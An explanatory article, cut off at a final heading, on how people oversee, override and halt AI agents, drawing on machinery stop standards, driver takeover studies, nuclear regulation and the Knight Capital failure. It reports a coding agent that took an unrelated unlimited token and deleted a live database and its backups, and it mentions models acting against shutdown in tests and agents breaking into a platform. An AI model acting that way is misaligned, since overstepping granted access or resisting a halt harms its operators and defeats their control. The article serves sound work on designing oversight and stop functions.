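# Human override and halt of AI systems: speed, error rates and the capture of overseers

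## What does it mean for a person to override or halt an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person to watch an AI system and giving them the power to refuse, reverse or stop what it does. Legislators, AI laboratories and companies rely on it as a safeguard because software sometimes fails in ways its makers did not foresee. The role is older than AI. Pilots supervise autopilots, and nuclear plant operators supervise automatic controls. People now also supervise AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that work through tasks by themselves, running commands, editing files and calling other software, whether or not anyone is watching.

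An overseer, the person responsible for overriding or halting an AI system, can intervene in several ways. A veto blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. An override reverses a single output or action, or replaces it with a human decision. A halt stops all or part of the system. After a veto, the system keeps running and may reach the same result another way. A halt prevents that but loses all the useful work in progress. An override can come after the action has taken effect, but only if someone can still undo it.

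In late April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of a small software company named PocketOS, gave a routine job to Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the job belonged in a staging environment, which is a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential did not match, the agent did not stop to ask. It found an access token with unlimited rights in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, reproduces the command, a single request containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a storage volume. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The whole episode took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS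 Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

### Before, during and after the action

A system has a human in the loop if it waits for a person's approval before acting, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. If the agent had displayed the deletion command and waited for approval while the developer was at lunch, the database would have survived. If it had instead displayed the command with a notice that it would proceed in sixty seconds unless somebody objected, it would have deleted the database before the developer returned.

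Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the approver as a gate and the watcher as a switch. The process produces no output without the approver's contribution, whereas the watcher can redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. They point out that a well-known scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, puts approval at level 5 and a limited time to veto at level 6, as though the veto window only gave the machine a little more freedom, even though silence means refusal at level 5 and consent at level 6.

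A developer watching the agent's log as it ran would have had an earlier chance to intervene, when the agent opened a file unrelated to its task, but very little time to act. A colleague who reads the log the next morning can restrict the token to protect the next database, but whether he can save this one depends on how the deletion works. Baum and Laux consider supervision live if a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes, so reviewing a batch of decisions held overnight before release qualifies.

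Railway's customers could reverse a deletion for 48 hours if they made it through the dashboard, the web page where they manage their databases. The same deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate and final, as Railway acknowledged in a post that Tom's Hardware quoted. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, so a person who learns of a deletion the next morning can still reverse it.

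Overseers may come to doubt that their review changes anything when it can only affect a system's future behaviour. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, but only one update of the assistant used their comments. New interface features made the work more stimulating and more sociable, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. A study of eight people in one course cannot settle much, but the tutors' doubt is fairly easy to explain, because a better interface does not connect a reviewer's comments to the system's behaviour.

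A person can also intervene before anything runs, by setting limits on what the agent may do. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which is too fast for a driver to correct in the moment but whose sensitivity a person can adjust beforehand. For PocketOS, the equivalent would have been a token that worked only in the staging environment.

A person cannot approve every action of an agent that takes long chains of steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such approval "impossible by construction" and adds that monitoring the agent requires a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at points chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. By that standard, deleting a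 live database merits a checkpoint, but reading an ordinary file does not. The checkpoint must also come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that an agent that asks only after an irreversible step has notified the person without giving them any control.

Baum and Laux think that clicking to approve an AI system's actions at a checkpoint does not by itself make a person an overseer. On their definition, an approver is part of the process, while an overseer stands outside it, with preparation and a real capacity to intervene. The *Singapore Consensus* counts approval checkpoints as a form of oversight, and so do most companies that sell agents. The disagreement is partly about words, since Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles. But they are right that a mandatory approval guarantees only a click. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*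 (2026) observes that agents which ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. Combining the roles can also create a conflict of interest, because a developer who approves her own agent's commands also wants the job finished. Baum and Laux suggest a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation, who looks at patterns across many decisions.

### The chain that every intervention must complete

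*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, models oversight as a control loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then watches what the intervention did. Adding what must be in place before and after those steps gives a chain of six links, which would run as follows in the database case.

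1. A sign appears. The log shows the agent taking a token from an unrelated file.
2. Someone notices it, among all the other lines in the log.
3. She judges it correctly: the token reaches the live system, where the agent has no business.
4. She has the right to decide, without first having to find a manager.
5. She acts. She stops the agent or revokes the token, and her command gets through.
6. The system reaches a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm once stopped.

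An intervention fails if any one of its six links fails. If p₁ is the probability that the first link holds, p₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on, the probability of a successful intervention is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆. If each link holds nine times in ten, that probability is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and making one link perfect raises it only to 0.59. If the sign of danger never appears, the probability is zero, even with a perfect stop button. The latency of an intervention, from the first sign of danger until the system has actually stopped, is the sum of the delays at every link. At PocketOS, that total had to be less than nine seconds.

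Gaube and colleagues list what can go wrong along the chain. Signs of a problem may be hidden, late or scattered across several systems. A badly designed screen may make them hard to see, and the overseer's prior beliefs may lead her to misread them. She may lack the permission, skill or willingness to act, or she may not dare to cause the disruption that intervening would bring. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between its two formally designated overseers, a weakness at the fourth link that greater alertness would not fix.

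Stopping an AI agent a second after it has sent a delete command does not recall the command, and stopping it halfway through reorganising data may leave the database in a worse condition than letting it finish. This is why Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to a halt "in a safe state".

### Misses and false alarms

An overseer can intervene when there is no need or fail to intervene when there is. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until it seems strong enough to warrant intervention. Each decision to intervene or not can then be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

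| | The overseer stops the action | The overseer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is dangerous** | Correct stop: she refuses to delete the live database | Miss (false negative): the live database is gone |
| **The action is harmless** | False alarm (false positive): she refuses to delete a leftover test database, and the work waits | Correct pass: the test database goes, as intended |

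The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the overseer allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the overseer stops. It takes both to describe an overseer. If an agent asks to take 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, an overseer who approves them all is right 99 per cent of the time but has a miss rate of 100 per cent. Refusing them all would cut the miss rate to zero, but the agent could then do none of its work. How many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one disaster depends on how much harm each would do and how common dangerous actions are.

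People usually discover a miss because something breaks, but they may never discover a false alarm, because the refused action did not run and nobody learns that it would have been harmless. An organisation that counts only its incidents will therefore know much more about its misses than about its false alarms.

### What the overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions that a person must meet for their oversight to be effective. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It excludes what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's decisions by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and about some action that would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course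 of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

In the database case, a developer might have full causal power but no information about what a deletion would destroy. Her screen shows "volumeDelete", a string of letters and digits, and buttons to approve or reject. She cannot tell whether the volume holds live data or practice data, or that the backups are on the same volume. She will therefore stop dangerous and harmless deletions at the same rate, q, and her decisions will be no better than chance. Her false-alarm rate is q and her miss rate is 1 − q. The two always add up to one, so more caution reduces misses only by raising false alarms equally.

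A colleague might have the information but no authority. He would recognise the identifier of the live volume and know what was about to happen, but he could neither stop the agent nor revoke the token, and the nine seconds would be over before he reached someone who could. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, describes several slower cases of the same failure in public administration. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, advisers could formally override the category that a profiling algorithm gave to a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when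 to intervene, so more than one condition failed.

Overseers may lack the right intentions even when the other conditions for oversight are met. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019, were formally responsible for reviewing its debt notices. The EDPS reports that they had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the notices, but that performance targets rewarded the number issued and many employees passed them on without proper review.

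Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the four conditions are vague. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Gaube and colleagues instead call oversight effective if it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can meet the first definition but not the second, since an alert, informed and well-meaning overseer with full authority may still misjudge a case. The four conditions are more useful for designing the overseer's role because they help identify what is missing, but deciding whether to rely on that oversight still requires a count of misses and false alarms.

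### Three purposes

Much confusion about oversight comes from expecting it to serve several purposes at once. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) separates practical reasons for oversight (a person can catch errors and take over when the system fails) from ethical ones, which include accountability and the place of human judgment in decisions about people's lives. Oversight can therefore be meant to prevent harm, preserve legitimacy, or ensure that someone can be held responsible, and an arrangement that serves one of these purposes can fail the others.

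Railway's 48-hour delay prevents harm even if nobody was watching when the command went out, but it gives nobody a new say or duty. Legitimacy concerns whether the people affected have reason to accept how a decision was made. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to consider his case, even if a risk score alone would err less often. But the appearance of human judgment can also lead people to accept a system without good reason. Sterz and colleagues report critics' charge that oversight merely serves to legitimise imperfect systems. Robodebt's formal reviewers are an example.

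The confusion does the most personal harm to overseers when responsibility is assigned, because the log always names whoever answered the approval prompt. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations, and the EDPS insists that adding a human must not become a way to deflect accountability. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for averting a risk only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Whoever designed the prompt may well meet all three conditions, but the developer who approved an unreadable string of characters does not, even though the log shows her name beside the deletion.

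## How is a stop function built so that it works when used?

Even when an overseer has noticed a danger and has the right to act, the stop command must still reach the system and leave it in a safe state. Both depend on engineering, and builders of factory machinery have worked on them for much longer than builders of AI agents.

### The emergency button on a machine

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, sets the rules that machine builders follow for the red emergency stop button. A single human action must trigger the stop at any time and in every operating mode. The stop must override everything the machine is doing except other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people. It must end the dangerous movement without creating new hazards or needing further human action.

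ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should not have to wonder whether an abrupt stop will throw a part across the room, because the designer should have dealt with that risk beforehand. A developer watching an AI agent reorganise a live database may not know whether halting it is safe, and the agent keeps working while she wonders what a halt would do to the data.

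The stop button supplements other safeguards and must not replace them. By the same reasoning, a halt button on PocketOS's agent would not have excused leaving a token with unlimited rights where the agent could find it.

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three ways to stop them. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts to rest or a mechanical brake stops it. That is safe for a light conveyor belt that stops almost immediately, but a heavy drum may keep turning. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the zone of operation while a machine coasts. Loss of power can also release a load. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, notes that a robot arm can drop on a worker when a leaking hydraulic line loses pressure. Switching off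 the pump could have the same effect unless something else holds the arm up.

A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it. This suits a heavy drum and most fast robot arms. On one ABB robot controller, the motors brake the arm and lose power after about one second, according to the manual's section *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

In a category 2 stop, the machine brakes but keeps its power so that the motor can hold its position. Universal Robots, which makes robots that work beside people, describes the typical use in its *Safety FAQ*. When someone steps through a light curtain, the robot stands still under monitoring until it can resume. This is safe for a routine interruption, but it relies on the electronics that keep the motor still. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, therefore rules it out for shutdown when there is danger.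 An emergency stop must cut the power, either at once or after braking. The motor manufacturer JVL restates the rule that the choice between the two depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

Letting go of the emergency button must not restart the machine. Under the ISO rules, the stop stays in force and blocks every start command until a person deliberately resets it. The reset allows a new start but does not trigger one. This leaves time to inspect the machine before it restarts. The cause of the emergency may still be there, and the person at the button may not be able to see a colleague who has reached into the far side to free a caught sleeve.

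Software often lacks this separation. Many companies run their programs under a supervisor program that relaunches anything that crashes, and many job queues hand an unfinished task to another worker. These features keep a website running at night, but they can also undo a halt within seconds. A halted agent needs the equivalent of a latched button, such as a stored flag that blocks it from running, which every launcher checks and only a person can clear.

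### What a halt leaves running

To pay an invoice or delete a file, an agent needs a running program (a process) and usually a credential that another system accepts. If the overseer stops only the process, the credential still works for any copy of the agent that holds it. If she revokes only the credential, the agent can keep running but can no longer use the systems that require it.

The hard stop that Stephen Bigelow describes in the trade publication TechTarget does both at once, and it is the closest thing in software to a category 0 stop. His "session quarantine", which suspends a task so that it can resume later, resembles category 2. Such a pause suits an agent that has come across an odd invoice and needs an answer about it. It is a poor choice when the overseer suspects the agent itself and the agent keeps its credentials during the pause, for the same reason that machine builders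 may not leave a machine under power in an emergency stop. A software version of category 1 would end the current step in an orderly way and then revoke the credentials.

The overseer also has to choose how much to stop. ISO's default for machinery is that each button stops the whole machine. Designers may divide the machine into sections if stopping everything would create hazards or disrupt production needlessly, but anyone at a button must be able to tell what it controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. In its August 2026 report on the break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said it was developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of workload,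 type of agent or test task.

| Scope of the halt | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A single command or request | The agent, which may reach the same result another way |
| One session | One task and the exchange around it | The agent's other sessions, and jobs this session has already queued |
| One agent | All of that agent's sessions | Copies and helper agents it started, credentials it passed on, half-finished transactions |
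| All work of one type | For example, every cybersecurity test | Similar work under another label, and changes already made to shared services |
| One model | Every agent that runs on the model | Agents that switch automatically to another model, and copies of the model elsewhere |
| A data centre | Everything in the building, including unrelated work | Copies in other buildings, and instructions already sent to outside systems |

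A wider halt catches more copies but interrupts more harmless work, so an overseer who has only a very wide halt has good reason to hesitate before using it. Even a wide halt can miss something, since powerful AI systems run across many computers and, as Axios points out, no single switch stops them. Stopping the process and revoking credentials are also separate steps, and someone must remember to do both. When OpenAI cleaned up after an earlier compromise in July 2026, it took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

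### An agent halted during a payment run

Suppose an agent is paying 200 invoices of £2,000 each. It sends the bank an instruction for each invoice and marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger when the bank confirms the payment. An overseer notices that some of the invoices look forged and halts the agent. At that moment the bank has confirmed 120 payments and has 15 more instructions in its queue. The agent has sent one other instruction but received no reply, so nobody at the company knows whether the bank received it. The agent has not yet reached the remaining 64 invoices.

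If the halt only ends the agent's process, the bank will keep working through its queue, and up to 16 more payments, worth £32,000, will leave the account. The ledger lists 80 unpaid invoices, so a restarted agent would send all 80 instructions again and could pay up to 16 invoices twice.

Restoring an earlier version of the ledger would not help either. TechTarget suggests rolling back transactions that a halt has interrupted, which works well for records the company controls. But rolling back the ledger would only erase the company's record of what it had paid, without retrieving the money from the supplier's bank account.

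A safe state for this payment run would look like this:

- The company has revoked the credential that creates payments, so no new instruction can leave.
- The bank is holding the instructions in its queue.
- The ledger lists the 16 doubtful payments as unknown, and staff have read-only access to the bank's records to find out what happened to each.
- Every instruction carries a unique number, so the bank will reject a duplicate if someone sends it twice.
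- The agent cannot start again until a person has resolved the doubtful payments and cleared the halt.

Recovering the money that has already gone to forgers is a separate job, and the halt should not wait for it.

If the run contains forged invoices, it is better to cut the agent off at once, because each further payment may cost £2,000, while an untidy ledger takes perhaps an afternoon to check. If the reason for the halt is unrelated to the payments, such as urgent server maintenance, waiting for the outstanding confirmations saves that afternoon, but the wait needs a deadline. Universal Robots lets users set a maximum time within which a robot must reach standstill, and a payment system could likewise revoke the credential after ten seconds, whether or not the agent has finished. It is also safer to leave the tidying up to a separate program than to the agent whose behaviour prompted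 the halt.

The company should make these choices in advance and build them into the button, so that the overseer only has to decide whether to press it.

### Permission that lapses

All the stops described so far need someone to send a command. If the overseer is asleep or the network between her and the agent is down, the agent keeps running. A dead-man control stops the system unless someone or something keeps renewing its permission to run.

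Industrial robots have a version of this on the handheld unit that operators use to program them. Universal Robots explains that in manual mode, the robot moves only while the operator holds a switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot, since a startled person may do either. The 2025 edition of the robot safety standard makes the switch mandatory.

For a software agent, the equivalent is a credential that expires after, say, one minute unless a separate service renews it. The overseer's silence then stops the agent, whereas in a veto window it counts as consent. TechTarget similarly recommends that an agent lock or drop to a limited mode if a network failure cuts it off from the system that controls it. An expiring credential is more dependable than an agent that locks itself, because the bank or database enforces the expiry even if the agent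 malfunctions.

OpenAI is building a partial version. Its staff are already expected to pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, and OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. The test would then stop even if the overseer had fallen asleep. But the automatic stop still depends on a monitor raising the alert, whereas an expiring credential needs no alert.

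A shorter permission stops a runaway agent sooner but makes needless stops more likely. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, independently of the others. An agent that renews its permission every minute does so 1,440 times a day, so its chance of at least one needless stop in a day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Renewing every ten seconds raises this to 58 per cent. Leaving time for a second attempt before the permission expires would prevent most of these stops, though not those caused by a long network outage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a ten-second permission might not have expired before it finished.

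If a program renews the agent's permission automatically, the agent will stop when that program fails but not when the overseer goes home. Requiring a person to renew it solves that problem but gives that person another prompt to click throughout the day. Some systems, such as one that controls a hospital's ventilation, would be dangerous to switch off abruptly, so the lapse of permission has to trigger a handover to simpler controls.

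### Chips that need a licence

In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building expiring permission into the hardware that runs AI systems. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published their report, *Secure, Governable Chips*. Every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a protected security module. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware (its built-in software) and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence key periodically, and the module would block any chip that needed a key but lacked a valid one. The issuer could therefore halt a data centre by withholding the next key.

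Much of the technology already exists. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. But CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions usually cannot withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. A first step would be to make chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, but these would help only where inspectors could visit. The scheme would also need a register of who owns the chips and agreement among the few countries that make them. More than a year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against tampering, possibly by states, as an open challenge.

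The proposal's main near-term purpose was to enforce export controls, and a licence that works against smugglers may be much too slow for an emergency. If the key lasts a month, a dangerous system could run for up to a month after the issuer decides to stop it. A key that lasts an hour would come closer to an emergency stop, but an outage at the issuer could then shut down compliant data centres. An expired licence also stops all work on a chip, including harmless work, and licensing has no effect on older chips without the module.

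Another objection is that whoever issues the keys can switch off other people's computers, and so can anyone who hacks or coerces the issuer. CNAS argues that its scheme needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors. In a December follow-up, CNAS (2024) is more guarded. It accepts that hardware controls can take undesirable forms and offers Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that protects customers' privacy, as an example of a good one. Even a well-designed licence would be a last resort for governments and manufacturers, and an overseer with a misbehaving payment agent needs a faster and much narrower control.

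### Keeping the stop independent

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message telling it to stop, but the message has to pass through the system that may have failed. An agent waiting for a slow tool may not read the message for minutes, one that has misunderstood its task may misunderstand the message too, and a frozen program cannot respond to it at all. Some AI models have also acted against shutdown in tests. TechTarget's advice to keep the kill switch outside the agent's control is therefore sound, although its claim that any agent able to ignore a kill switch will do so is overstated and supported only by an argument about how agents pursue their goals.

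An independent stop must work through controls that the agent has no permission to change. For example, the bank can refuse the agent's credential, the network can drop its connection, or the host computer can end its process. The overseer must be able to reach these controls even when the agent has overloaded the systems it uses. The same principle applies to factory robots. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Universal Robots runs its safety functions over two channels that monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable them.

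A second way of stopping the agent adds little if it depends on the same equipment as the first. Suppose a company has two, each of which fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if the overseer has to log in through the same service to use either, and that service is down one time in 1,000, she will be unable to stop the agent at least that often.

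MuleSoft claims that its kill order works even if the agent tries to evade it. Customers can verify this for their own agents only by testing it.

### Rehearsing the stop

A stop function may go unused for years, so a fault can remain hidden until someone needs the function. Suppose such faults occur on average once in five years and only a test reveals them. With one test a year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, and the stop function is out of order roughly 10 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to less than 1 per cent.

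Each test of an emergency stop puts stress on the machine, and Control Design, a trade magazine, relays advice to weigh that stress against the risk and to test more often where an accident would be more likely or more severe. With software, testing mainly interrupts work. The setup also changes more often than most machinery does, and the stop may not reach a new tool, credential or helper agent, so a company should repeat the test after such changes as well as at fixed intervals. A test on a practice copy interrupts nobody, but it can miss a credential or queue that exists only in the live system. TechTarget therefore favours shutdown drills while the agent is in production.

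For the payment agent, a drill could use small payments between the company's own accounts. A tester would halt the run at a time not announced to the staff responsible for it, count the payments that left afterwards, try each of the agent's credentials to see whether any still worked, and compare the ledger with the bank's records. The tester would then reset the halt and check that the agent stayed off until someone gave a separate order to start it.

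## How fast must a person act, and how fast do people act?

A drill measures how quickly the stop function works once somebody uses it. In a real emergency, people must first notice the danger, report it, decide what to do and perhaps get permission, and those steps can take far longer than the stop itself. Whether the total time is short enough depends on how soon the harm becomes serious or impossible to undo.

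### A budget for delay

A latency budget compares the two. With the clock starting at the first sign of danger, it requires that

detect + notify + judge + authorise + act + settle < time to serious or irreversible harm

Detection ends when a person or a monitoring program registers the sign, and notification ends when the news reaches someone who can respond. Settling is the time the system takes to reach a safe state after the stop command.

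Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices adds a forged one to a batch at 18:00, and the bank will pay the batch at 9:00 the next morning. An hourly check flags the invoice by 19:00 and sends an e-mail, which the accountant opens when she arrives at 8:00. At a second company, the agent makes an instant payment of £2,000 every two seconds. That company can afford to lose £60,000, so it has one minute to stop the agent. The other delays in the table are also invented but plausible.

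| | Overnight batch | Instant payments |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60 min | 5 s |
| Notify | 780 min | 10 s |
| Judge | 20 min | 60 s |
| Authorise | 15 min | 120 s |
| Act | 2 min | 5 s |
| Settle | 3 min | 10 s |
| **Total** | **880 min** | **210 s** |
| **Time to harm** | **900 min** | **60 s** |

The first company stops the payment with 20 minutes to spare, so it could lose the money if a train ran late. For nearly nine-tenths of the total time, an e-mail sits unread. Teaching the accountant to judge invoices twice as fast would save ten minutes, while telephoning a colleague on call would eliminate most of the overnight wait.

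At the second company, getting permission takes longest. If the overseer may stop the agent without asking, the total falls to 90 seconds, which is still too long because her judgment alone uses up the whole minute. The company could let a program stop the payments. It could also slow them to one every ten seconds. The agent would then take five minutes to lose £60,000, and even the original response time of 210 seconds would be fast enough.

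### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured human intervention times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until something goes wrong. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

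Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to respond in urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. In experiments that compared conditions directly, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over, but an overseer who has never had to stop a system would lack that practice. A handful of studies found that a sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual warning.

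Motivation explains some of the slowness. The group that averaged almost 20 seconds had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future studies to distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they choose to.

Individual times vary widely around these averages. Conditions with a longer average also had a larger standard deviation (the correlation was 0.82), so whatever slows people down also makes them harder to predict. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Eriksson and Stanton that drivers under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, with a long tail of slow responses. This spread matters because, as Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, write in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, "Collisions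 are outliers in the TOT [takeover time] distribution".

A driver can still be in danger after taking over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, treats takeover time as only the minimum that a driver needs. Wang and Zhou collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, where the driver had been supervising the system throughout. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They compared the smallest time to collision (the seconds left before impact at the current closing speed) in the five seconds before the handover with the smallest in the five seconds after. In 78.5 per cent of cases it was lower afterwards. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

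That means a budget that ends when the driver touches the pedal is too short. It does not mean the drivers made things worse, because a closing gap usually keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some participants braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision, and it cites other researchers who would rather have the car stop by itself than ask the driver to take over. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study in which drivers could sleep on the way, used a compromise in which the car sounded warnings for 30 seconds and then stopped.

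### Why the slowest responses matter most

Suppose two people take turns watching an AI agent that can do irreversible damage ten minutes after the first sign of trouble. Anna always stops it after four minutes. Ben stops it after one minute 95 per cent of the time, but takes 40 minutes the rest of the time because he has left his phone in another room. Ben is faster on average, at 2.95 minutes, but he misses the deadline in one emergency out of 20, while Anna always meets it.

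If harm accumulates steadily instead of arriving all at once, the average response time matters more because it determines the expected loss. Even then, a company that could survive twenty incidents that each lasted one minute might not survive a single incident that lasted 40 minutes.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a plant that relies on an operator's action in an accident to show that the operator has time for it. In its guidance for reviewers, the NRC (2016) asks for a calculation of the time available, based on how the plant behaves, and a separate estimate of the time required. The estimate covers steps such as acknowledging the alarm, choosing the right procedure and starting a pump, and it must allow for diagnosis, communication and walking to the equipment. If the action needs more people than the minimum crew, the estimate also includes the time to call them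 in.

The plant must also leave a margin between the two times. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible error. The NRC looks more closely if the margin is under 30 minutes, but 30 minutes is not a minimum response time. The plant must then time its crews in a realistic simulator. Their average must not exceed the estimate. Each crew's own time, with the margin added, must also fit within the time available, so one slow crew is enough to fail the test. A plant that cannot find a manual procedure that passes should consider automation.

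A case at the Salem plant in New Jersey shows how such an estimate can go wrong. After a small leak, operators would have to switch the emergency cooling to another water supply, a partly automatic process that originally involved more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure, allowing a total of 11.3 minutes. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explains that the hardest case was a valve failing to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the crew evaluations left out both the extra steps it would require and plausible mistakes. The owner therefore had not shown that 11.3 minutes would be enough if the valve failed or an operator made a mistake.

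According to the same notice, designers made most nuclear safety systems start automatically, and regulators approved limited operator actions in a few cases. An operator may put the plant into a safe condition, but may not replace the automatic protection of its safety limits. Anyone who wants to rely on an operator must justify it, and ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an American industry standard, sets time tests for deciding which actions designers may leave to an operator.

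### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

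Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In the preceding days, a technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a setting that switches a feature on, which had once activated an old function called Power Peg that was still on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally used a counter of filled shares to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and had not retested the function.

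When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

The first sign had come at 8:01, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The latency was about two and a quarter hours when counted from the first e-mail.

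Senior staff noticed the unusual positions at the opening. But their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions also appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technologists searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg too.

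The problem was therefore detected soon after the opening, and the staff spent nearly all the 45 minutes trying to work out what was wrong. To justify stopping the router, they only needed to know that Knight was buying and selling billions of dollars' worth of shares for no reason, but nobody had decided in advance that this was enough reason to disconnect it.

A faster person would not have helped much. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. If the unwanted positions built up at an even pace, they passed that limit in the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build one.

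### Trading pauses and kill functions

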